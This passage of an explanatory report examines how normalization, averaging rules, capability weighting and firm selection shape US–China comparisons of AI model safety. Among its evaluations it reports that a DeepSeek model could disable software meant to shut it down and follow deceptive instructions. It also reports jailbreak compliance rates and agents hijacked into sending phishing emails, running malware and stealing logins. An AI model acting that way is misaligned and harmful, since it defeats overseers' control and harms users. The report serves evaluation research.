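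Some leaderboards use the term "mean win rate" for a model's average percentile rank over several tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) discusses how this average depends on which models are listed. It also describes an alternative, which is to compare two models at a time and count the tests on which each does at least as well as the other. By that count, DeepSeek beats Grok and loses to the other four American models, and removing Grok doesn't change those four results. However, the count ignores the size of the differences.

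The distortion is much smaller when models' scores are widely spread. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published AIR-Bench results from the same day for the five American firms and three Chinese ones, in four risk categories. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 37 to 70 points, depending on the category. Scaling the categories separately raises the American lead from 13 points to 23, which is less than double.

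Scaling does not change which country is ahead in either dataset, but it could in others. Suppose country A leads by 20 points on a test where the pool's scores span 80 points, and country B leads by 2 points on a test where they span 4. A is 9 points ahead on the raw average. After min-max scaling, A's lead on the first test becomes 25 points and B's lead on the second becomes 50, so B is ahead by 12.5 points on average.

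Fixed goalposts would be the better choice for HELM Safety. Goalposts of 0 and 1 leave the raw scores unchanged. Goalposts of 0.40 and 1 would widen the lead from 5.6 to 9.3 points, but DeepSeek would score 0.78 whether or not Grok was included. The evaluator would still have to justify 0.40 as the minimum, preferably before seeing the results.

### How far one good result can make up for a bad one

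Once the tests share a scale, someone has to combine them. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, review the available methods. They present the most familiar ones as versions of a single formula, the generalized mean:

M(p) = ( Σ_i v(i) × x(i)^p )^(1/p)

Here v(i) and x(i) are again the weights and the normalized results, and p sets how much compensation the formula allows. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which for five equally weighted scores is the fifth root of their product. As p goes to negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

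DeepSeek's raw scores of 0.47 on HarmBench and 0.95 on XSTest show how the three methods differ. Under the arithmetic mean, one extra point on XSTest makes up for one point lost on HarmBench. Under the geometric mean it takes about two, because the number needed is the ratio of the XSTest score to the HarmBench score, which rises as the HarmBench score falls. Under the minimum, no XSTest score can make up for the loss. If DeepSeek had scored a perfect 1.00 on the four benchmarks other than HarmBench, its arithmetic mean would have been 0.894, its geometric mean 0.860 and its minimum still 0.47.

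The next table shows the results of applying each rule to each firm's five raw scores and then taking the plain mean of the American firms' scores. The figures are on a 100-point scale, and the leads were calculated before rounding.

| Rule | American firms | DeepSeek | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 92.2 | 86.6 | 5.6 |
| Geometric mean | 90.9 | 83.6 | 7.4 |
| Minimum | 72.0 | 47.0 | 25.0 |

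The American firms lead under all three rules, and DeepSeek is fifth of the six models each time. Taking the minimum produces the largest gap because every model except GPT-5 has its lowest score on HarmBench, so this rule compares the models almost entirely on that one benchmark.

The rules also differ in which improvements they reward most. If Grok's HarmBench score rose from 0.40 to 0.50, Grok's arithmetic mean would rise by 2 points, its geometric mean by 3.6 and its minimum by 10. According to the OECD, geometric averaging likewise gives countries more reason to work on their weakest areas, and countries with low scores tend to prefer the arithmetic mean.

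There is a good safety argument for limiting compensation, since someone harmed by a jailbroken model gains nothing from its fairness on BBQ. But the minimum is very sensitive to measurement error. The lowest of several noisy scores is often low partly by chance, and adding more tests can lower the minimum but never raise it. A failed test run can also badly distort a model's overall score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's suspect zero on BBQ would reduce its overall score to zero under either the minimum or the geometric mean.

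### Zeros created by the scale

The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Raw benchmark scores are rarely zero, but min-max scaling gives a zero to the lowest-scoring model on each test, however well it did.

In the HELM Safety example, the geometric mean of the scaled scores is zero for three of the six models. Grok and DeepSeek come last or tie for last on several benchmarks, and Llama 4 Maverick gets a zero because it came last on BBQ, where it scored 0.93. As a result, a model with a raw mean of 0.906 gets the same score as one with 0.838. The geometric mean also puts Gemini (0.67) ahead of Claude (0.65), although Claude's raw mean is more than five points higher. This happens because Claude's 0.96 on XSTest is only a quarter of the way up that benchmark's narrow range.

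A common fix is to add a small number, called an offset, to each score before multiplying. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which proposes a scorecard for systems that read financial documents, does this but notes that the result depends on the offset. Its formula would give DeepSeek a scaled score of 0.04 with an offset of 0.001, 0.09 with 0.01 and 0.25 with 0.1. The paper recommends using such composites only as secondary summaries, alongside all the component scores and separate pass-or-fail requirements.

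The Human Development Index also uses a geometric mean, according to UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025), but its fixed goalposts prevent accidental zeros. The country with the lowest life expectancy gets a zero only if that figure is 20 years or less. Evaluators who want a failure on one test to disqualify a model can set the threshold openly, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise.

### One quantity counted twice

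Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, combines min-max scaling with a geometric mean and is frank about the problems. The study tested twelve models, ranging from very small ones to DeepSeek-V3, first with plain harmful requests and then with the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts. An appendix combines four sub-scores:

- the success rate of the jailbreak prompts
- the share of confused replies that neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply
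- the uplift, meaning how many points the jailbreak prompts add to the success rate of the plain requests
- the gap between success rates for cybercrime and for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 100 on Pal's composite, DeepSeek-V3 about 91, and the smallest Qwen model 0. Pal points out that the best model on each sub-score automatically gets 100, that a zero on any sub-score makes the composite zero, and that the composite counts jailbreak success twice. Uplift, the jailbreak success rate minus the success rate of plain requests, has a correlation of 0.996 with the jailbreak success rate itself. Plain requests succeeded less than 17% of the time on every model, while jailbreaks succeeded 9% to 71% of the time, so the subtraction barely changes the ordering. Pal offers the composite as a description of each model's profile, "not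 as a calibrated metric."

Jailbreak success therefore has about half the total weight, although each sub-score nominally has a quarter. Recomputing the composite without the uplift moves DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3.5-mini by only about one point each. Double counting would matter more if a country's models did well on the duplicated quantity and badly on the others.

Overlap can be just as strong between separately designed tests. *BenchScope* (2026) examined results for 4,576 models on six capability benchmarks from a widely used leaderboard. Two of the benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.96, and by the paper's measure all six together carried about 1.7 independent signals, so an average over them would cover less than the number of benchmarks suggests.

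But a high correlation is not always a reason to drop a test. In an OECD example about how ready businesses are for the internet, the share of firms that use it and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the two may still measure different things. Tests on similar subjects can also produce very different scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 on HarmBench but 0.97 and 1.00 on the other two benchmarks of harmful requests, so the three are not interchangeable. An evaluator who finds overlap can merge the tests, cut their weights, or use a method such as the Choquet integral. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to give overlapping indicators less combined weight than the sum of their separate weights.

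### Seventeen methods on invented data

The choice of combining rule may matter less than these examples suggest. da Silva Vieira and colleagues applied the plain mean and 16 other methods to an invented dataset of ten countries and five indicators covering the environment, health, education and income. Thirteen of the 16 produced rankings that had a rank correlation of between 0.88 and 0.99 with the mean's. Even ranking countries by their minimum score, which had a correlation of 0.88, moved no country by more than two places.

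The exceptions were a method based on pairwise comparisons (0.75) and two that derive the weights from the data (0.55 and 0.56). One of those two gave the environmental indicators negative weights, so it ranked a country with the worst possible environmental results first. Simple addition with a plausible set of unequal weights produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.92 with the equal-weight ranking, so changing the weights affected the order about as much as using a different combining rule did.

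This is a fair reason not to spend most of the effort on choosing between an arithmetic and a geometric mean. But the dataset is small and fictitious, and the review did not examine alternative normalizations, even though normalization multiplied the HELM Safety gap by more than four. A correlation over ten countries is also weak evidence about the order of any one pair. The geometric mean had a 0.97 correlation with the plain mean but still swapped the countries in second and third place, and a swap like that would reverse the result of a comparison between the United States and China.

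## Combining capability and safety into one risk score

The previous section covered rules for averaging indicators that all measure safety. Some risk scores also include capability, which here means how well a model can perform a dangerous task when it doesn't refuse. A model that answers every question about making a pathogen does little harm if its answers are wrong. A much more capable model that refuses 95% of those questions may do more harm, because the answers it gives are correct. A refusal test would still rank the more capable model as much safer.

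AI developers often treat a model's limited capabilities as evidence that it is safe. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes comparing a new model's capabilities with those of earlier models to infer its relative risk. For example, an evaluator might check whether the new model scores consistently lower than another on biology benchmarks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements. A capability threshold is the point at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and the company would need new protections.

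Once a model passes a capability threshold, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to cause serious harm and has to rely on safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the basic plan for preventing misuse through companies' own interfaces. The plan relies mainly on classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful outputs. If only one country's models are above the threshold, a comparison has to weigh that country's mostly effective safeguards against the other country's lack of capability. Including capability in the risk score counts against the country with the stronger models.

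### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

The best-known score of this kind for national comparisons comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that works on AI safety. It launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 with a report on the third quarter of that year. The report covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The scoring has four steps:

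1. Concordia looks separately at four domains: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, meaning AI that acts outside human direction.
2. Capability benchmarks show what a model can do. CyBench, for example, uses hacking exercises, and BioLP-Bench asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The results give a Capability Score.
3. Safety benchmarks show how a model behaves. SOSBench measures refusals of harmful scientific requests, StrongReject tries 31 jailbreak methods, and MASK measures honesty. The results give a Safety Score, on which higher is safer.
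4. Concordia combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety.

The choice of capability benchmarks matters as much as the choice of safety tests. In the year before the first report, the top score on WMDP-Cyber, a test of cyberattack knowledge, rose from 68.9 to 88.0, or 28%. The top score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7, or 66%. If safeguards had stayed the same and risk had grown in proportion to capability, the cyber risk score would have grown more than twice as fast with the second benchmark as with the first.

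Safety scores don't mean quite the same thing in every domain either. In biology, a refusal withholds dangerous help from a user. In the loss-of-control domain, Concordia treats honesty as a proxy and an early warning, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Honesty doesn't block harm the way a refusal does, so it is less natural to treat it as removing a share of the risk.

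Concordia also works for one of the companies it monitors. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), for which Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two sides agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Those protections are sensible, but Concordia still ranks a company that pays it, which is a reason to want other groups to repeat the tests.

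### A strong guarded model and a weak unguarded one

The simplest index that rises with capability and falls with safety is a product:

Risk = C × (1 − S / 100)

C is a capability score and S a safety score, both from 0 to 100. The part in parentheses is the share of harmful attempts that safeguards fail to stop. This is a generic formula for showing the arithmetic, and its results are not Concordia scores. Another simple index subtracts safety from capability, then shifts and halves the result so that it stays between 0 and 100:

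Risk = (C − S + 100) / 2

The two formulas disagree about a pair of invented models.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Product | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, well guarded | 80 | 85 | 12 | 47.5 |
| Weak, unguarded | 10 | 0 | 10 | 55 |

The weak model scores as slightly less risky under the product, because it has little capability for safeguards to hold back. It scores as riskier under subtraction, because its missing safeguards raise its risk score more than its low capability lowers it. The ranking under the product is also fragile, since raising the weak model's capability from 10 to 15 would raise its risk to 15 and make it the riskier of the two.

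Multiplication also gives a model with a perfect safety score a risk of zero, however capable the model is. That is reasonable if S measures the true share of attacks that safeguards stop, but a benchmark includes only attacks its designers know about.

### From the first report to a claim about countries

In Concordia's first report, GPT and Claude had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, then declined. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, and biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored much higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

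Some of these differences came from weak safeguards. On the biology part of SOSBench, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests, and 35% refused less than 20%. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks.

The results from 2025 describe models that their developers have since replaced. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, and on August 12 it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise even as safeguards improve if capability grows faster. But a new version can also bring new tests or a new scale, so comparing the August increase with the 2025 percentages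 would require scoring the same models under both versions.

The first report attracted wide press coverage. AI Safety in China lists articles in People's Daily, a Xinhua newspaper and the South China Morning Post, which ran two. A claim that Chinese models were as risky as American ones would need a summary figure for each country, but the report's ten main findings include no such figure. They cover model families, the highest Risk Index so far, and the difference between open-weight and proprietary models.

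The findings about families give at most partial support to the claim that American and Chinese models are similarly risky. An American family and a Chinese family were among those with sharp increases in risk, so some individual models may have posed comparable risk. But the two families with consistently low risk were both American, which counts against parity between the countries' models overall. Country averages could show parity or a gap, depending on how many models from each family they included.

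Concordia found that open-weight models were generally on a par with proprietary models in capability and safety, apart from notably lower scores in biology. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but so are some American ones, including Meta's Llama 4, so this finding does not establish that the two countries' models are equally capable and safe.

Even the parity between open and proprietary models holds only while their safeguards are in place. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Under the product formula, the strong model from the invented example would go from a risk of 12 to 80 if its safety score fell to zero. A Risk Index based on models as released therefore understates what a determined user could do with an open-weight model. Adjusting for this would raise the risk score of any country that openly releases its most capable models,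 which at present is mainly China.

### A maximum that can only rise

The first report's most quotable figures were one-year increases of 31% in cyber offense, 38% in biological risk, 17% in chemical risk and 50% in loss of control. All four describe the cumulative maximum, the highest Risk Index of any model released up to a given date. A safer new model can't lower this maximum, so it can't show whether the typical model became more or less risky.

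Suppose four older models have Risk Indices of 40, 30, 30 and 20, and developers then release four more with indices of 52, 16, 12 and 8. The cumulative maximum rises 30%, from 40 to 52, even though the average index of the new models is 22, which is 27% lower than the old models' average of 30. A cumulative maximum also cannot show the real declines in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families.

The maximum also tends to rise as evaluators add models. If indices were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the expected maximum would be 83 for five models and 95 for twenty. A country with many releases would therefore tend to have a higher maximum than a country with few, even if their typical models were equally risky. SemiAnalysis counts hundreds of Chinese releases, so this effect could be large in a comparison that included every release.

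Best-so-far lines make sense for capability because a later, weaker model does not undo an earlier model's achievement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses them to show when models first reached a given level. Models managed apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, for example, and began completing expert-level ones in 2025.

The best reason to use a cumulative maximum for risk is that people can keep running an open-weight model after its developer has released a safer one. But a company can withdraw a proprietary model or strengthen its safeguards, and the maximum would still include the old score even though the danger may no longer exist. A fairer chart for proprietary models would show the highest index among those still available, so the line could fall as well as rise.

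### An index based on behavior

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard has its own Risk Index, which leaves out capability. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the index as the average of six tests of risky behavior. The dashboard ranks capability separately, with one leaderboard for text and one for vision.

Ranking capability and risk separately reveals combinations that a single score would hide. When the newsletter appeared in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led both capability leaderboards but came ninth on risk. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on capability and had the lowest risk score, 33.6, so high capability evidently did not have to come with high risk on these tests.

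Capability still affects some of the behavior scores. The overconfidence test compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on hard academic questions. If two models are both 90% confident, one that is right 30% of the time has a gap of 60 points and one that is right half the time has a gap of 40, so the more knowledgeable model looks safer. The biology test measures how useful a model's answers are, so a model that tries to help but gets the facts wrong could look safer than one that gets them right.

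In the later dashboard results that the Future of Life Institute used, the American group looked safer, with an average of 45.5 against the Chinese group's 57.0. Adding capability to the score could reverse that order. If an evaluator multiplied each group's average by its capability, the two groups would tie when the American group was 25% more capable, and a larger gap would make the Chinese group look safer. If the evaluator instead averaged capability with the dashboard figure, they would tie when the American group led by 11.5 capability points.

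With invented capability scores of 80 and 67, the two rules put different countries ahead.

| Group | Capability (invented) | Dashboard risk | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 80 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 62.8 |
| Chinese | 67 | 57.0 | 38.2 | 62.0 |

The American group looks less risky when capability and safety are combined by multiplying, but more risky when they are combined by averaging. The margins are small, but neither method is obviously wrong, and both use the same behavior tests.

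This kind of reversal lasts only as long as the capability gap. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as able to match the agentic abilities (skill at carrying out tasks with tools) of models like Claude Opus 4.8. If the two groups were equally capable, the American group would keep its lead under both rules. Chinese models that benefit from a capability adjustment today could lose that benefit within one release, even if their safeguards stayed the same.

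### Keeping the two dimensions apart

Concordia offers the Risk Pareto Frontier as an alternative to its own index. A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. The name comes from economics, where a Pareto frontier usually contains the best available options, but this one contains the most worrying models. In the first report, most of the models on the frontier were reasoning models.

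The next table adds three invented models to the earlier two. The last column gives an example of the weight capability would need, in a weighted average of capability and missing safety, for each model to rank as the riskiest. Nearby weights give the same result.

| Model | Capability | Safety | On the frontier? | Riskiest with a capability weight of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 85 | Yes | 90% |
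| B | 70 | 60 | Yes | 67% |
| C | 60 | 70 | No | Never |
| D | 40 | 25 | Yes | 50% |
| E | 10 | 0 | Yes | 10% |

Model C is off the frontier because B is both more capable and less safe. Any index that rises with capability and falls with safety must therefore rate B as riskier than C. The order of the models on the frontier, A, B, D and E, depends on how the index weights capability and safety.

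But being on the frontier is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Barring ties, the most capable model is always on it, even with excellent safeguards, because no other model has a higher Capability Score. The least safe model is always on it too, even if it has very little capability. Four of the five models in the table are on the frontier, including one that scores 85 on safety and one that scores 10 on capability.

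Counting each country's models on the frontier is therefore a mistaken way to compare countries, because a country with the world's most capable model would get at least one entry for that reason alone. Comparing models in pairs is sounder. If for every American model there were a Chinese model that was both more capable and less safe, China would have the higher maximum risk under any reasonable index. If the American model were more capable and less safe in some pairs and the Chinese model in others, ranking the countries would require an explicit judgment about how much capability matters.

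### The hidden exchange rate

Critics of combined scores object that they leave that judgment implicit in the formula. Under the subtraction formula, each extra point of capability requires one more point of safety to keep risk constant. Under the product, it requires roughly (100 − S) / C points of safety, which varies by model. The strong, well-guarded model needs about 0.2 points, while the weak, unguarded one needs about 9.

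Risk depends on both capability and safety, and leaving capability out of the score is also a weighting choice, because it gives capability a weight of zero. Under a pure safety score, a model that could help design a weapon gets the same rating as one that could not, if they refuse equally often. This is a reason to include capability, but it does not justify any particular formula or show that one point on a hacking benchmark should count as much as one point on a refusal test.

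Benchmark points are also a poor guide to the amount of harm. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons requests, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so Gemini looks about four times as easy to break. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed 69% of the time against Gemini and 25% of the time against Astra. With 100 attempts, the figures would be almost 100% and 76%. The value of better safeguards therefore depends on how many times an attacker tries, and multiplying or subtracting capability and safety scores does not account for this.

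One remedy is to measure safeguards in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. All four models are American, so safeguards varied widely within one country. A dollar cost is easier to interpret than a score out of 100, but it doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do after the jailbreak.

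Capability thresholds avoid the need for a continuous exchange rate between capability and safety. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, separates the measures for such models from stricter ones for frontier models. A rule like this might require no safeguards for models with a capability score below 50 and a safety score of 90 for models above it. The weak, unguarded model would pass, and the strong one would fail with its safety score of 85. The drawback is that a model with a capability score of 49 needs no safeguards, while a nearly identical one at 51 needs very good ones.

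Thresholds and formulas both give misleading results if capability is measured only against rivals. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues for judging the risk of Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. Suppose a Chinese model scores 60 on a capability test where models' scores range from 20 to 80. Min-max scaling puts it at 67 out of 100. If an American company then releases a model that scores 100, the Chinese model's scaled score drops to 50, and its risk score under the product formula falls by a quarter, even though it is as dangerous as before.

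A more direct approach is to test for the harmful result. AI Safety in China reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. An attempt succeeds only if the model agrees to help and can write working code, so the figure reflects both safeguards and capability without a formula to combine them. The same test on American models would allow a direct comparison, at least for this type of misuse.

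Such tests still require judgment, because working code can do a little damage or a lot, and a total across cyber, biological and chemical misuse would need weights for the severity of each. Risk modeling is meant to make these judgments explicit by estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The field has not settled how to do this for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews five research traditions, compares two leading approaches, draws on a workshop of 22 experts, and ends with an agenda of open questions. Until someone can tie benchmark scores to expected harm, a combined Risk Index is best read alongside its two components and the formula that combines them.

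## Which firms stand for a country, and how far one firm moves the result

A country's score depends on which firms represent it. Evaluators often decide this before any testing, when they choose whose models to test. A firm they leave out has a weight of zero in the country's score, however safe or unsafe its models are.

### One Chinese company and two American ones

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared DeepSeek with leading American models. It ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main security results:

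- Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

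These results are strong evidence that the DeepSeek models were less safe than the American models in the test. How far they apply to Chinese and American AI in general depends on how well the chosen firms represent the others. DeepSeek was the only Chinese company tested, and the American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which later took the top two places in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. CAISI did not include xAI, whose Grok-4 did slightly worse than DeepSeek R1 on HarmBench that autumn, so adding it would probably have narrowed the gap.

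One more model on either side could have changed the figures a lot. If 8% is the plain average of the four American models, a fifth model as weak as R1-0528 would have raised it to about 25%. A second Chinese model that matched the American average would have lowered the Chinese figure from 94% to 51%. With both additions, the American group would still have been ahead.

Later results on aiXamine show that Chinese models can differ this much. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek-R1 on jailbreak resistance. One company's result is enough to disprove a claim about every firm in a country, such as "Chinese models all resist jailbreaks," but not to show what most of the country's firms are like.

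For some decisions, one firm's result is the right evidence. A company deciding whether to build a product on DeepSeek needs to know how DeepSeek behaves, and an average that included Alibaba and Z.ai would be less useful. The same is true of government purchasing. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation during federal procurement.

The 2025 result has limits even as evidence about DeepSeek. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, not through the developers' services. That would leave out any filters DeepSeek adds to its own app. CAISI could not have run GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 this way, because their weights are not public, so the test may have compared DeepSeek models without such filters to American models that had extra protections.

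The figures are also old. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

### From DeepSeek to "foreign AI"

Officials quickly applied the result to a much larger group. Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, described the evaluation as covering "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." Foreign AI includes French and South Korean models, which CAISI had not tested. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a narrower reaction, that "PRC models are easier to subvert," but this still generalized from one company to the People's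 Republic of China (PRC).

American lawmakers also treat Chinese models as one class. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that the risks from Chinese models are growing as they become more capable, and warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. The foreword compares Chinese AI with telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well.

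The concern that Chinese law can force a developer to cooperate with the state applies to every developer under that law, whatever its test results. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a precedent from 2024, when the US government banned products from the antivirus company Kaspersky because Russia could compel its cooperation, however well the software performed. But jailbreak rates vary from firm to firm, so a national claim about them needs results from several firms.

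### Tests of Kimi that asked different questions

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from a second Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI published results on capability, censorship and downloads, but no jailbreak or agent-hijacking rate. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek's weakness to these attacks was typical of Chinese models. In the censorship test, Kimi agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% when questioned in English.

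CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, within days of the model's release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking ability. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In another, ExploitBench, models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Most cyber-capable US models |
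|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |

The 76% is the average for top American models reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), which does not name the models. CAISI (2026) also found a capability gap, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

The American column contains models that the evaluators picked for their hacking ability. That is a sensible way to measure how far Kimi K3 is from the frontier, but the column doesn't represent American firms in general.

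The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. There is no comparable result for the American models, because UK AISI and CAISI disabled their system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards switched on. Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the American models, but the assessment can't show whether its safeguards were also worse.

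### The complaint about too little testing

The Just Security article, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, argues that governments test Chinese models too little and too slowly. CAISI had released five reports on them since January 2025. The UK institute has existed since 2023 but published only on American systems before 2026. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment there. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but according to the article the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The article proposes regular joint testing with allies and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a solid American program.

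The complaint is fair when applied to national comparisons. Neither evaluation of a Moonshot model includes a jailbreak rate that can be compared with DeepSeek's 94%. Uneven testing can also distort a comparison in either direction. Models that outsiders test more will have more published failures, but their developers also get more chances to fix them.

The article claims more than this thin evidence supports. It proposes standards that a model from any country could meet, and predicts that "no Chinese model would come close." It also says that CAISI has found each new Chinese model to be more ideologically aligned with the party. Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't fit that description. CAISI rated it about as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528, and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

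### Results that developers never report

Developers' own safety results have even larger gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* checked which of nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks the developers of seven popular models had reported. They had reported only five of the 63 possible results. Claude Opus 4.5 has three, and GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large have one each. Gemini 3, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have none.

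DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only Chinese model in the table, so these reports cannot support a comparison between the United States and China on any of the nine benchmarks. Its developer did report results on six of nine capability benchmarks. Stanford HAI cautions that developers may have run internal tests where the table has blanks.

When a firm has no published result, an evaluator can leave it out or enter a zero. Leaving it out gives the same country mean as assuming the firm matches the average of the country's other firms with results, which is generous if developers tend to publish good results and withhold bad ones. Entering a zero treats a missing result as total failure, which is usually too harsh.

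A third approach is to work out what the missing score would have to be to change the result. For example, the Future of Life Institute's four benchmark sets have no results for Meta, so the last column below shows the Meta score at which the two countries would tie.

| Benchmark set | US mean without Meta | China mean | Meta score that gives a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.92 | 0.86 | about 0.64 |
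| AIR-Bench | 0.83 | 0.86 | about 0.98 |
| TrustLLM | 0.59 | 0.58 | about 0.54 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is safer) | 45.5 | 57.0 | about 103 |

On HELM Safety, Meta would have to score far below its older Llama 4 Maverick, which got 0.91, to put China ahead. On AIR-Bench, Meta would have to beat 0.94, the highest score of any company in the index, to put the United States ahead. On the dashboard, even a score of 100 for Meta would leave the American group slightly safer. TrustLLM is the only one of the four where an ordinary score from Meta could decide which country leads.

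### Nine firms in the July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute gave each company an overall score out of 4.3. The American companies scored 2.66 (Anthropic), 2.28 (OpenAI), 2.01 (Google DeepMind), 1.32 (Meta) and 0.65 (xAI). The Chinese companies scored 0.88 (Z.ai), 0.87 (Alibaba Cloud) and 0.47 (DeepSeek), and Mistral scored 0.33. The institute publishes the index twice a year, so a winter edition may soon replace these figures.

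The institute started from the Arena leaderboard of April 11, 2026, which ranks models by capability. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It did not choose the firms to represent their countries. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its research. The index leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, Amazon and Nvidia, whose models appear in Stanford HAI's charts.

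| | US (5 firms) | China (3 firms) | Europe (Mistral) | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 1.04 |
| Median | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Best firm | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.78 |
| Worst firm | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The American group leads by every summary measure, but the size of the lead varies by a factor of ten. It is largest when comparing each country's best firm and almost zero when comparing the worst. Among the American firms, Anthropic scores 2.01 points above xAI, almost twice the gap between the country means, while the three Chinese firms are within 0.41 points of each other.

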